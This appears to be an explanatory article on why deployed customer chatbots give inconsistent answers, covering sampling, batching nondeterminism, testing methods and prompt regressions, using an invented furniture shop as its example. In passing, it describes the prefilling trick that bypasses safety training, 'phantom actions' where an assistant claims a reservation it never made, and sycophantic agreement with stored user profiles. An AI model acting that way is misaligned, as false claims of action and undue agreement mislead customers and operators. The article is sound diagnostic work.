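# Inconsistency in deployed chatbots: changes of tone, invented stock and out-of-scope referrals

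## How a customer assistant produces an answer, and what counts as inconsistent

A customer assistant is a program that answers a business's customers in ordinary language, usually in a chat window and sometimes by phone or email. Most recent ones use a large language model, which is software that produces text piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text so far. The business that deploys the assistant is the *operator*. The company that supplies the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is the *provider*.

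The model composes each reply afresh, so two customers who ask the same thing can get different answers, and some of the differences are harmful. A friendly assistant may become brusque without the business intending it (*tone drift*). It may state a product, price or stock level that the operator's records do not support (*hallucinated inventory*). It may also send the customer to a person, firm, number or page that the operator has not approved for that request (*out-of-scope referral*).

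The example here is an invented garden-furniture shop whose assistant handles 40,000 conversations a month. After each change, the staff rerun a *fixed test suite* of 500 tests, whose inputs and pass conditions they wrote in advance. A customer asks whether the teak bench is in stock and whether the shop can assemble it. The stock record shows no teak benches, with a delivery due in three weeks. The shop does not assemble furniture and has not approved any outside firm to do it.

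### From the customer's message to the reply

The shop's software puts the bench question into a much longer text and sends all of it to the model. This text begins with the *system prompt*, the operator's standing instructions, which the software sends with every conversation. They include the shop's name, the manner to adopt, the subjects to decline and the phone number for complaints.

The model also receives the conversation history. A language model keeps no memory between requests, so the surrounding software resends the earlier messages each time, and in a long conversation it has to shorten or summarise them. A detail lost in this step can no longer affect the reply. Some providers now manage the history themselves. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, on October 30, 2026 the company switched its Agents API, a service that manages whole sessions for operators, to condensing the history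 in the background by default, which changed the behaviour for operators who had never touched the setting. The prompt and the history can both go wrong without any change to the model. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about its programming assistant to a lowered default setting, a fault in the handling of history and one added prompt instruction.

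For anything the system prompt does not cover, the software uses *retrieval*, which means it fetches documents or records and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. Here it might fetch the bench's product page and the shop's page on delivery and assembly. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) stress in *AI Assurance*, a testing guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks, that retrieval and text generation fail separately. The search can return the wrong page, or the model can write something that the right page does not support. A correct answer does not prove that the search worked.

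The assistant may also be using an old copy of a page. Intercom updates its customer-service assistant, Fin, immediately when an operator edits a public help article in Intercom's own system, and usually within minutes when a connected knowledge source changes. It copies ordinary website pages only once a week. If the furniture shop used such a product and kept its assembly policy on its website, the assistant might not receive a correction made on Tuesday until the following Monday.

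Product pages rarely change, but the number of benches in the warehouse changes daily, so the assistant must check stock through a *tool call*, a request the model makes to outside software. The stock system returns a number, the shop's program adds it to the input, and the model writes the sentence for the customer. In many designs, the model's own output determines whether the lookup happens. Without a lookup, the model can still write a fluent sentence about stock. It can also tell the customer that it has reserved a bench when no matching tool call exists, which is called a *phantom action*. Microsoft advises people who build such assistants to test their tools thoroughly, because the software that plans the steps treats every tool as reliable.

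All this material then goes to a specific version of a model. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that each model ID refers to a fixed snapshot whose weights, the numbers produced by training, never change. Some other names can be reassigned to newer models. OpenAI last did this with "chat-latest" on October 7, 2026, while recommending other models for production use. Even an operator who picks a fixed version can't keep it indefinitely. According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline, and will shut down GPT-5 on December 11, 2026.

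The model outputs probabilities for the next piece of text, and software picks from them according to sampling settings such as temperature. Operators can no longer control these settings on some models. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does not accept a custom temperature, and Anthropic removed the setting from the version of its programming interface dated October 21, 2026.

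The picking happens on the provider's servers, which also change. Anthropic warns that its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change while the model ID stays the same, occasionally causing minor differences in behaviour. It tells customers who notice a difference on a previously stable ID that such an update is the most likely cause. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed a more serious fault, an image-encoding error that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. A shop whose customers send photographs of cracked slats would have had reason to follow that advice, even though it had changed nothing itself.

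Some operators never deal with a provider because they rent a finished assistant from a platform vendor, a third party with its own timetable for changes. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* describes how Fin's core answering model went from versions of OpenAI's GPT to Anthropic's Sonnet 4.0 and then to Intercom's own Apex, which now runs practically all of Fin's English chat and email conversations. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) classes this kind of instability as a separate risk, since behaviour can shift with no visible change to the operator's code.

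### Old scripts

Before language models, chatbots followed decision trees with replies that staff had written, and many of those replies are still in place. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building assistants, generated answers can be the main source of replies or only a fallback for questions that the authored topics, which are scripted conversations, cannot answer. The planning software can also start a topic when the topic's description seems to match the customer's need, even if the customer has used none of the trigger phrases, so a script can appear in conversations its writer did not anticipate.

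In early 2026, customers of Woolworths, Australia's largest supermarket chain, complained that its assistant, Olive, asked for their date of birth and then talked about its own mother. According to RNZ's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026), the company said a team member had written the birthday replies several years earlier to make Olive more personal, and that it had now removed them. By this account, the replies did not come from a language model and were written before Woolworths announced a partnership with Google in January to extend what Olive could do.

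Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, thinks anything resembling a birthdate probably triggered the old script. This is his reading of the company's statement, and Woolworths has not confirmed it in detail. In the University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026), he also describes Olive giving wrong prices for basic items and answering a question about one product's price with its stock status and the pickup fees. Gal attributes the wrong prices to a weak connection with live price data. If he is right, customers saw one erratic assistant, but its faults lay in two unrelated layers, and deleting the script would not have fixed the prices.

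The table sets out who holds each layer, with a change at the furniture shop that could escape the other parties.

| Layer | Who controls it | A change that others may not hear of |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Operator, sometimes with text from a platform vendor | Marketing staff cut the lines about greeting customers |
| Conversation history | Operator's software, or a provider's session service | The provider alters how it condenses long conversations |
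| Retrieval | Operator's content staff; the vendor that copies the pages | The web team rewrites the assembly page and the old copy stays in use |
| Tool calls | Operator and the suppliers of its other software | The stock system's supplier renames a field and lookups come back empty |
| Model version | Provider builds it; operator or vendor selects it | The vendor moves all its customers to a new model |
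| Sampling settings | Operator or provider, depending on the model | The provider adopts a new default |
| Servers | Provider | The provider installs a new safety classifier |
| Scripted replies | Operator | The employee who wrote them leaves and the scripts stay |

### Three answers about one bench

Suppose three customers send the shop the same question on the same afternoon. The first gets the reply "Out of stock. Due in three weeks. No assembly." The other two get a warm reply, and this difference is called tone drift. The first reply is accurate, but it leaves out the greeting and apology that the shop's system prompt requires when an item is unavailable.

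The second reply reads: "Thanks for getting in touch! Yes, the teak bench is in stock and can be with you by Friday. We don't offer assembly, I'm afraid, but the instructions are easy to follow." The shop has no such bench in stock. The third reply is correct about stock and has the right tone, but it adds, "We don't assemble furniture ourselves, but Tarrow & Pell Assembly will be happy to help." The shop has no link with any such firm and does not know whether it exists, what it charges or whether it is insured.

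The wording of an answer alone does not show which layer is at fault. The false stock claim could come from a lookup that failed or never ran, or from an old product page. The model could have invented the assembly firm or taken it from a leftover script about a former partner. This difference does not matter to the customer, and it may not matter in law either. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Gal recounts that the tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told people.

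### What makes two answers inconsistent

Two answers to the same question are inconsistent when they differ in something the operator has a rule or record about: a fact, a commitment, the manner of the reply, or where it sends the customer. Other differences, such as "sold out" in one reply and "out of stock" in another, leave no customer worse off, and an operator gains nothing by paying to remove them.

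Researchers have drawn similar lines, though not quite in the same place. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, ask that equivalent questions get the same core information however the customer phrases them. An answer about warranty cover must not change with the phrasing, while personalisation may still colour the conversation. They accept real differences where a person's circumstances justify them, as when a tutoring program adapts to what a student already knows. Their formal version takes K equivalent prompts P, each with its context C, and requires that the information content H of the outputs should hardly vary:

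Var(H(C₁, P₁), …, H(C_K, P_K)) ≈ 0

This test is too weak for a shop because it compares amounts of information, and "the bench is in stock" and "the bench is out of stock" contain about the same amount. The definition in words is better for this purpose.

Ma, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe a more usable test, from Alibaba's cloud-computing support, in *Adapting Technical-Service LLM Agents with Latent Logic Augmentation*. It compares two replies on five points: the account of policy, the steps the customer should take, the information requested, the direction of any clarifying question, and the range of problems covered. A substantive conflict on any one point makes the pair inconsistent, while differences in synonyms, sentence order and layout do not count. A language model applying these criteria matched human experts on 91.5 percent of 152 judgments, so people and software can apply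 the distinction in much the same way, at least to technical support tickets.

The five points don't cover tone. Ma and colleagues give an example of two instructions that they treat as paraphrases. One formally tells the customer to restart a virtual machine, and the other is breezy and opens by asking whether the customer has tried turning it off and on again. Treating these as equivalent is reasonable for an engineer with a broken server, but the furniture shop has a written rule about warmth, so the same difference in tone would be a defect there.

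Two replies can also differ in substance and both be good. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a customer asks how to tell which data tables have already been synchronised. A support agent could reasonably ask what kind of task the customer is running, or point to either of two pages. Ma and colleagues therefore added a second check for whether a differing reply would still resolve the customer's problem. At the shop, one reply might ask which size of bench the customer wants while another gives the stock for both sizes. This difference is acceptable variety unless the shop has a rule about asking first.

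An assistant can correctly say that a bench is "in stock" on Monday and "sold out" on Wednesday if the last one sold on Tuesday. Anyone comparing the two answers needs the stock record as it stood when each was given.

### Consistent and wrong

Agreement between answers does not prove that any of them is true. If the shop's retrieval system holds an old product page for a week, the chatbot may tell every customer that week, in the same friendly words, that the bench is available. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) treats self-consistency and agreement with reality as separate requirements and reports no effective method of achieving both at once. Badagi and colleagues classify an input that fails in more than half of its repeated runs as a "consistent failure".

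Grading answers one at a time can miss contradictions between them. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) ran 270 questions about computer security and privacy ten times on each of five models. It counted a question as consistently answered if a model's ten answers were more likely than not to support one another. By this fairly lenient standard, between 89.6 and 97.4 percent of questions were answered consistently, depending on the model. Yet two answers from Claude 4.7 about whether HTTPS, the secure form of web connection, makes a site safe contradicted each other, even though each scored 9 or above for quality. One listed encryption and a check on the site's domain as guarantees, while the other said encryption was the only one.

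Stock answers can be checked for consistency against the stock record, because answers that all match the record also match one another. There is no such record for tone, and a rule such as "be warm" is so loose that two replies can both follow it and still sound as if they came from different shops. Inconsistent tone of this kind can be found only by comparing the replies.

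## Why an unchanged assistant answers the same question differently

Even if the furniture shop changes nothing for a week and the teak bench stays out of stock throughout, two customers who type the same question can get different replies. This is because the software builds each reply from *tokens*, which are short words or parts of words, and picks each one partly by chance.

### The first word

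For every position in the reply, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a score. A formula named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities.

Suppose only two openings for the bench reply have any real chance: "Thanks", which begins the warm reply and scores 2.0, and "Out", which begins the curt one and scores 1.8. At a given temperature, their probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores, here 0.2. At temperature 1, "Thanks" is chosen about 55 percent of the time and "Out" about 45 percent. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 is equivalent to doubling the gap, and changes the split to about 60 and 40. Even at 0.1, "Out" would still open roughly one reply in eight.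 If the gap were 3, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would cut the rarer opening from about 5 percent to a quarter of one percent. A lower temperature therefore suppresses unlikely openings strongly but has much less effect when the scores are nearly equal.

After the software picks a token, it adds it to the text, and the model scores the possible next tokens using the longer text. The likely continuation of "Thanks" is "for getting in touch", while that of "Out" is "of stock", after which the greeting that the shop requires no longer fits. A token can also lead to a claim about stock. If the next sentence begins with "Yes", the most natural continuations describe a bench that the customer can buy.

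*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) cites two experiments that show how much the opening of a reply affects the rest. Qi and colleagues found that starting a model's reply with a few tokens of a compliant answer was enough to bypass its safety training. Wang and Zhou started replies with each of several probable first tokens, then always took the top-scoring token. This produced lines of reasoning that the standard method had missed, so an unlucky first token can also keep a model from giving a good answer it could have produced.

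The random draw can also decide what the assistant does. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses an invented refund request as an example. At temperature 1, the example's scores give the assistant a 64 percent chance of looking up the order, 20 percent of passing the case to a person, 14 percent of asking a question and 2 percent of refusing. At temperature 0.5, the chance of a lookup rises to 87 percent. If the shop's assistant has to choose whether to check stock, a similar draw can determine whether it answers from the stock record or guesses.

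The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, a program that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, or seed. In principle, an operator could repeat a reply exactly by fixing the seed. Hydari and Iqbal point out that some providers accept a seed but promise only their best effort to reproduce the reply, because their servers may change.

### Temperature 0

The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software that offers this setting usually takes the highest-scoring token each time. This removes the random draw, and many operators therefore expect identical replies. The replies often still differ, because the scores can vary slightly from one run to the next.

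The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. A language model performs a vast number of such additions for every token.

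*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, argues that results vary mainly because batch sizes vary. Servers process requests from many users together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The software splits up its additions differently for different batch sizes, which can change the result for a given request. A computation is *batch-invariant* if its result for one request stays the same whatever the size of the batch. The paper argues that a common explanation, that the many processing units on a graphics chip may finish in a different order each time, is mostly wrong. Repeating the same large multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip gave identical results every time.

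Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant software, all 1,000 answers were identical.

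That first split was harmless, and a reply about a bench might well end before its hundredth token, but a near tie can come at any point. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how token probabilities shifted when four open models processed the same prompt in batches with different other prompts. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 hardly moved, but those between 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, and the shop's 55/45 opening is well within that range. Because batching changes the odds before the software draws a token, it also affects replies at ordinary temperatures.

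Stored computations are a second source of rounding differences. The shop's system prompt is the same in every conversation, so a server can process it once and reuse the result, which is called prefix caching. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested its effect on small open models that carried out 80 tool-using tasks, one request at a time, always taking the top-scoring token. Every rerun matched the original exactly in all ten configurations with caching off, but turning it on caused between 8.8 and 77.5 percent of the tasks to take a different course when rerun, depending on the configuration. When the researchers restored the cache to the same state before each request, the differences disappeared. The servers were behaving predictably, but what they had stored depended on earlier requests, which a user cannot see.

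Compressing a model's weights to lower precision made the effect larger. Operators who run their own models often do this to save memory, for example by reducing each number from 16 bits to four. For one model with seven billion parameters, cached and uncached runs diverged on 37.4 percent of tasks at 16 bits and 82.5 percent at four. Most of the increase came from the server's arithmetic for compressed weights. When the researchers converted the four-bit weights back to a 16-bit format, keeping their rounded values, the runs diverged on only 33.4 percent of tasks.

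The same study found that whether caching changes the chosen token depends on how close the top two scores are. In the four-bit model, caching changed the token at 22 of the 90 positions where the scores were between 0.1 and 0.3 apart, and at none of the 8,038 positions where the gap was above 3. The shop's "Thanks" and "Out" would fall in the 0.1 to 0.3 range.

An ordinary accuracy score would not show any of this. On 500 school mathematics problems, the four-bit model got 453 right without the cache and 459 with it, a difference that chance could easily produce, but twelve problems had changed between right and wrong. The models tested had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the exact rates probably don't apply to the large models that providers host.

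Suzuki (2026) tested hosted models more directly in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*. Suzuki sent 70 prompts to seven commercial models, reaching each model through two routes, such as the provider's own service and a cloud company's. Each prompt contained public documents about blood glucose meters and asked whether they met a requirement. The model had to answer "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine" and quote its evidence. Suzuki sent every prompt five times on each of two consecutive days.

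Twelve of the fourteen combinations of model and route changed at least one label. In one case, five runs of Claude Opus 5.5 on the same day produced all three labels. The passages cited as evidence changed more often than the labels. On the first day, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its label on 11 of the 70 prompts and cited different passages on 23.

Most of the fourteen combinations could not be run at temperature 0. Eight rejected the setting, and four accepted it but ignore it, according to Google's documentation. The remaining two both used Claude Haiku 4.5, which still changed four labels at temperature 0 through Anthropic's own service. Through Amazon's service it changed none that day, and its full output varied on two prompts instead of 31. The names of the provider and model therefore don't fully describe what an operator has tested. Caching did not explain the variation on the OpenAI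 routes, where two runs were equally likely to differ whether or not the server had reused stored text.

A test run on a single day can miss changes in a model's labels. On each of two days, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave each prompt the same label in all five runs. But between days, the label changed for one prompt through one route and for two prompts through the other, although the model identifier stayed the same.

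Suzuki also tested batch-invariant software on an open model, Gemma 4 31B, running on his company's own server. With eight senders working at once, the model produced identical output every time. Without the software, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts, and the label changed on five. The software made the run 18 percent slower. With Thinking Machines' earlier, less optimised version, a test job took 42 seconds instead of 26. Even with the software, some labels changed on another type of graphics chip, so an operator has to keep the hardware fixed too. No one outside Suzuki's company has yet reproduced the full system. An operator who rents a hosted model cannot install the software on the provider's servers.

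### Other words, other histories

Deterministic serving guarantees the same output for the same input, but customers rarely word the same question identically. One asks, "Is the teak bench in stock?" while another writes, "Any chance of getting that teak bench before the weekend?"

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how rewording a question affects a model's answers. They had a model rephrase factual and mathematical questions several times each, and used automatic checks to remove versions whose meaning had shifted. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed in 92 to 98 percent of cases that the two versions asked the same thing. Thirteen models then answered the questions with random sampling switched off. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points, but for up to 23 percent of questions, depending on the model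 and the test, the verdict on the original wording differed from the most common verdict across the rewordings.

The newest models in that study were GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, so current models may do better. Some of the disagreement in the hosted GPT models may also have come from the servers. Still, the finding matters to a shop that tests only one wording of each question, because a pass on that wording is weak evidence about how the assistant will handle others.

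Some rewordings change a model's output more than others. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reworded the instructions for a text-labelling task while keeping their meaning. Using synonyms shifted the results by about three percentage points, which was within the range of chance. Turning verbs into nouns, as in changing "do you assemble benches?" to "is bench assembly available?", shifted them by 16.5 points. Versions with restructured clauses differed from the others by 8 to 28 points. Testing an assistant by replacing "bench" with "seat" will therefore probably underestimate its sensitivity to rewording.

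Earlier turns in a conversation also affect the answer. In *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026), some questions came up more than once across 100 conversations with a Llama 3.1 model. For some of these questions, the model showed the behaviour under study after one conversation but not after another. This happened more often when the conversation had stayed on one topic. A customer who has spent ten minutes complaining about a late delivery may therefore get a different answer about the bench than a customer who has just arrived.

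Some assistants also store notes about returning customers and add them to the model's input. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for two kinds of harm from such notes. In the first, an irrelevant note affects an answer on another subject, and the median failure rate was 53 percent. In the second, a stored belief or trait shifts the answer towards what the user already thinks, and the median was 97 percent. These figures are a poor guide to failure rates in everyday use, because the researchers searched for combinations of notes and questions that made models fail. They do show that most of the models tested have the weakness.

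*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) compared answers with and without a stored profile of the user. With the profile, undue agreement rose by 45 percent in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent in GPT 4.1 Mini, but GPT 5.1 showed no such increase. At the shop, a returning customer who insists that the bench must be available might get a more agreeable answer than a stranger would. Staff who test with a new account would never see this, because the account has no stored profile.

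### Measuring baseline variation

Baseline variation is how much answers to the same input differ when the operator has changed nothing. To measure it, the shop first has to keep everything it controls constant. It should record the system prompt, the model identifier, the settings and the route to the model, and connect the assistant to a frozen copy of the stock record. Using a copy also keeps the tests from reserving real benches. Hydari and Iqbal recommend such copies, or recorded tool results, and advise logging everything the model received and every tool call it made. The final answer alone often doesn't show where two runs began to differ.

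The best source of test questions is the shop's own conversations. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* drew its 270 questions from a large collection of real chats, taking 30 from each of nine subject areas so that rare subjects got as much attention as common ones. It used single messages because only 10 of 171 relevant messages depended on earlier conversation. Shop customers probably send more follow-ups, such as "and can you put it together?", so some test questions should include the preceding turns. Each question also needs several wordings, including one with a different sentence structure. If the assistant stores notes about customers, some runs should include them.

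The shop could test these variations one at a time, first repeating identical inputs to isolate the effects of sampling and serving, then varying the wording and the history separately. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026), a study of models that summarise customer feedback, measures disagreement between runs and breaks it down by where the answer changes.

Ten runs per question is common, but it detects only frequent problems. If an assistant gives a wrong answer with probability q, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. A fault that occurs 45 percent of the time therefore has a 5 percent chance of being missed in five runs, a limit that Suzuki acknowledges for his own experiment. Ten runs leave the same chance of missing a fault that occurs 26 percent of the time, and it takes 59 runs to lower that rate to 5 percent. The shop might run most questions ten times and reserve the longer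 series for prices, stock and referrals, where a wrong answer does the most harm.

Suzuki's Gemini result is a reason to repeat the whole set on at least two days. It also makes sense to test during both busy and quiet hours, since batch sizes depend on how busy a server is. Forty questions in three wordings, with ten runs on each of two days, come to 2,400 requests. Suzuki put the cost of his commercial tests at $1,291 for roughly 10,000 requests with much longer inputs.

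Comparing exact text is a nearly useless way to score consistency at ordinary settings. Nicholson (2026) sent GPT-4o mini the same prompts 20 to 30 times at temperature 0.7, and about 99 percent of the outputs were distinct (*Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*). That figure doesn't measure whether any facts changed. Counting shared words is not much better, because "the bench is in stock" and "the bench is not in stock" differ by one word.

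*Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* scored how consistent repeated answers to the same question were in meaning. For each question, the researchers listed the points that a good answer should cover. Language models then picked out the sentences in each answer that addressed those points, and a separate program checked whether the sentences from one answer supported or contradicted those from another. Each question had ten answers, so its consistency score was the average over 45 pairs. In a test on 50 pairs of answers, this method matched the researchers' own judgment better than two measures of general similarity did.

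The shop can use a simpler version for facts, but it needs to score tone separately. It extracts four items from each reply: the stock status, the delivery date, the answer about assembly, and any firm or number the reply gives the customer. It then compares these with the record and across replies. If eight of ten replies say the bench is out of stock and two say it is available, 16 of the 45 pairs of replies disagree, or 36 percent.

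### Right on average, right every time

One way to summarize the results is average success, the share of all runs that were right. Another is pass^k, which measures how often the assistant is right on all k tries at the same question. τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents, introduced this measure. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k succeed is pᵏ.

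| Success on one try | All three tries | All eight tries |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 92% |
| 95% | 86% | 66% |
| 90% | 73% | 43% |
| 80% | 51% | 17% |

An assistant that answers the question about the bench correctly 95 percent of the time has only about a two-in-three chance of answering it correctly for eight customers in a row.

The shop cannot simply raise its overall average to the eighth power, though. Suppose it tests 100 questions and gets an average of 95 percent. If each question succeeds 95 percent of the time, the all-eight figure is 66 percent. If 95 questions always succeed and five always fail, it is 95 percent, and the shop has five definite faults to repair. It therefore has to calculate the measure for each question and then average. With n runs of a question, c of them right, the estimate is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain no failure:

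C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If nine of ten runs are right and k = 8, nine of the 45 possible sets contain no failures, which gives an estimate of 20 percent. An estimate for a single question is rough, but averaging over many questions makes it more stable.

A model's average accuracy can drop only slightly while its answers become much less consistent. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models each multiple-choice question ten times and counted a question as consistent if at least nine answers agreed, whether or not they were correct. When they raised the temperature of a small Llama 3 model from 0.3 to 1.0, its average accuracy fell only from 64.5 to 61.6 percent, but the share of questions it answered consistently fell from 79 to 50 percent. For a much larger Llama model, that share fell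 only from 98 to 94 percent.

The average is the right figure for estimating how many customers will get a wrong answer this month. If 400 people ask about the bench and the assistant is right 95 percent of the time, about 20 will be misinformed. The all-k measure is more useful for judging whether the shop can rely on a particular answer, for example before it lets the assistant quote delivery dates without a human check.

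The shop can also use the baseline to interpret later tests. If two of ten replies were curt before an edit to the system prompt and three of ten are curt afterwards, the edit may have had no effect. If nine of ten are curt afterwards, chance is a very poor explanation for the increase.

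## What goes wrong after a change to the prompt, the tools or the model

Once the furniture shop has measured its baseline, it can look for *regressions*, behaviours that were right before a change and wrong after it. They often affect behaviour that seems unrelated to the edit. For example, a new line in the prompt about reply length can make the chatbot leave out an apology, and an update to the stock supplier's software can make a sold-out bench look available.

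### A new line in the prompt

Suppose the manager finds the assistant long-winded and adds a line to the system prompt: "Answer in 25 words or fewer." A good reply to the bench question takes 32 words: "Thanks for getting in touch! I'm sorry, but the teak bench is out of stock. We expect more in three weeks. We don't offer assembly, but the instructions are easy to follow." Older lines in the prompt require the greeting and the apology. The prompt doesn't specify which part to drop, so one customer may lose the greeting and another the delivery date.

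A new line in the prompt can also change replies without contradicting an old one. The model uses the whole prompt to score every token, so a line about refunds can shift the first word of a reply about benches. As with temperature, the effect is largest when the top scores are nearly tied. If the refund line moves the gap between "Thanks" and "Out" by 0.5 in favour of "Out", the share of warm openings falls from 55 percent to about 43. If "Thanks" starts with a lead of 3, the same shift only lowers the share from 95 percent to 92. One edit can therefore change the answers to a few questions a lot and barely affect hundreds of others, and the manager can't tell which by rereading the prompt.

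For this reason, Badagi and colleagues treat a prompt as a specification of behaviour. They want teams to keep every version and rerun their tests after each edit. If a shop's marketing staff can add a line to the prompt through a settings page, the shop may have no record of when the chatbot's greeting disappeared.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Anthropic has described a failure of this kind in Claude Code, its programming assistant. A new model, Opus 4.7, wrote more than its predecessor, which helped on hard problems but used more tokens. While preparing for the model's release, Anthropic added an instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more detail. The company tested the instruction internally for several weeks, found no regression, and released it with the model on April 16.

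After users complained, Anthropic tested the prompt again with a broader set of evaluations, removing lines to measure the effect of each (ablation). One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on April 20. Anthropic says the instruction caused the damage in combination with other prompt changes, but does not explain how. One possibility is that models work through a problem partly in the text they write, and 25 words between steps leaves little room for that. The instruction was meant to restrain Opus 4.7, but it also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

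The length limit was the last of three changes behind about seven weeks of trouble. On March 4, Anthropic had lowered Claude Code's default "reasoning effort", a setting that controls how long the model works on a problem, from high to medium. At high effort, some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly weaker results and was much faster on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices reminding them they could change the setting, but most left it at medium, and on April 7 the company restored the higher default.

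Anthropic's change of March 26 was meant to make it cheaper to resume a Claude Code session that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation history, so that the model has a record of why it took the previous steps. The software was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, but a bug made it keep deleting reasoning at every later turn. In these resumed sessions, the assistant forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

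The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in resumed sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on April 10.

Laid side by side, the dates show why the complaints were so hard to interpret.

| Period in 2026 | Lowered effort default | Fault in resumed sessions | Length limit |
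|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 to 25 | Active | | |
| March 26 to April 6 | Active | Active | |
| April 7 to 9 | | Active | |
| April 10 to 15 | | | |
| April 16 to 19 | | | Active |

The first change did not affect users who had chosen an effort level by hand, and the second did not affect those who never left a session idle. For several days in mid-April, none of the three changes was in force, at least for people who had installed the fix. Taken together, the complaints looked like a broad, erratic decline in the model. Anthropic started investigating in early March but could not at first distinguish the reports from normal variation in user feedback, and neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. The company had already confirmed that the service that supplies the model to other businesses was unaffected.

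The 3 percent drop was measured in a coding product, so it doesn't show how much a length limit would harm a shop's assistant. But a shop's assistant has the same parts that failed there: a system prompt, default settings and a history that software trims. A customer who asks about the bench at noon and returns to the same chat at two may have to repeat a postcode, or get a different delivery date because the software has dropped the earlier one. Tests that open a new conversation each time cannot reveal this.

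The shop would probably also get less warning than Anthropic did. Programmers use Claude Code for hours and can notice that it has got worse. Most of the shop's customers have only one conversation with the chatbot, and a customer wrongly told that the bench is in stock has no reason to complain until it fails to arrive on Friday.

### Tools that return the wrong thing

The shop's program reads the number of benches from a field in the stock system's reply. Suppose the supplier renames that field from "qty" to "on_hand". The program still looks for "qty" and finds nothing. What happens next depends on how the programmer chose to handle a missing field. If the program stops with an error, somebody will notice. If it fills the gap with a zero, the assistant will tell customers that everything is sold out, including goods on the shelf. A test that asks about the teak bench would still pass,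 since that bench really is out of stock. If the program hands the model a blank, the model has to continue from text showing a lookup that returned nothing, and a sentence offering the bench for sale may be a likely continuation.

A timeout can do similar damage even when nobody has edited anything. If the stock system takes too long to respond, the program stops waiting. Some programs then return an empty list, just as they do when the shop doesn't sell the product, so the customer may read that the shop doesn't sell teak benches at all. Lookups are most likely to be slow on a busy Saturday, so staff who test on a Tuesday morning may never see the problem.

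A reservation request that times out may or may not have gone through. The stock system may have reserved the bench but sent its confirmation too late, in which case a second attempt could reserve another one. Or the request may never have arrived. If the assistant then tells the customer that the bench is reserved, a search for phantom actions will miss this unsupported claim, because the log contains a matching tool call. The search also has to check the call's result.

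Models are poor at detecting wrong results from their tools. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a web search, a second language model and a program that runs code, then replaced the results with plausible wrong ones. On average, the models adopted the false results 68 percent of the time for web search and more than a third of the time for each of the other two tools. The false results often replaced answers that the models had got right without any tool. The models' written reasoning sometimes included doubts about a result or even the correct answer. The models also often made more tool calls than usual, so an unexplained rise in lookups per conversation would be worth a shop's attention.

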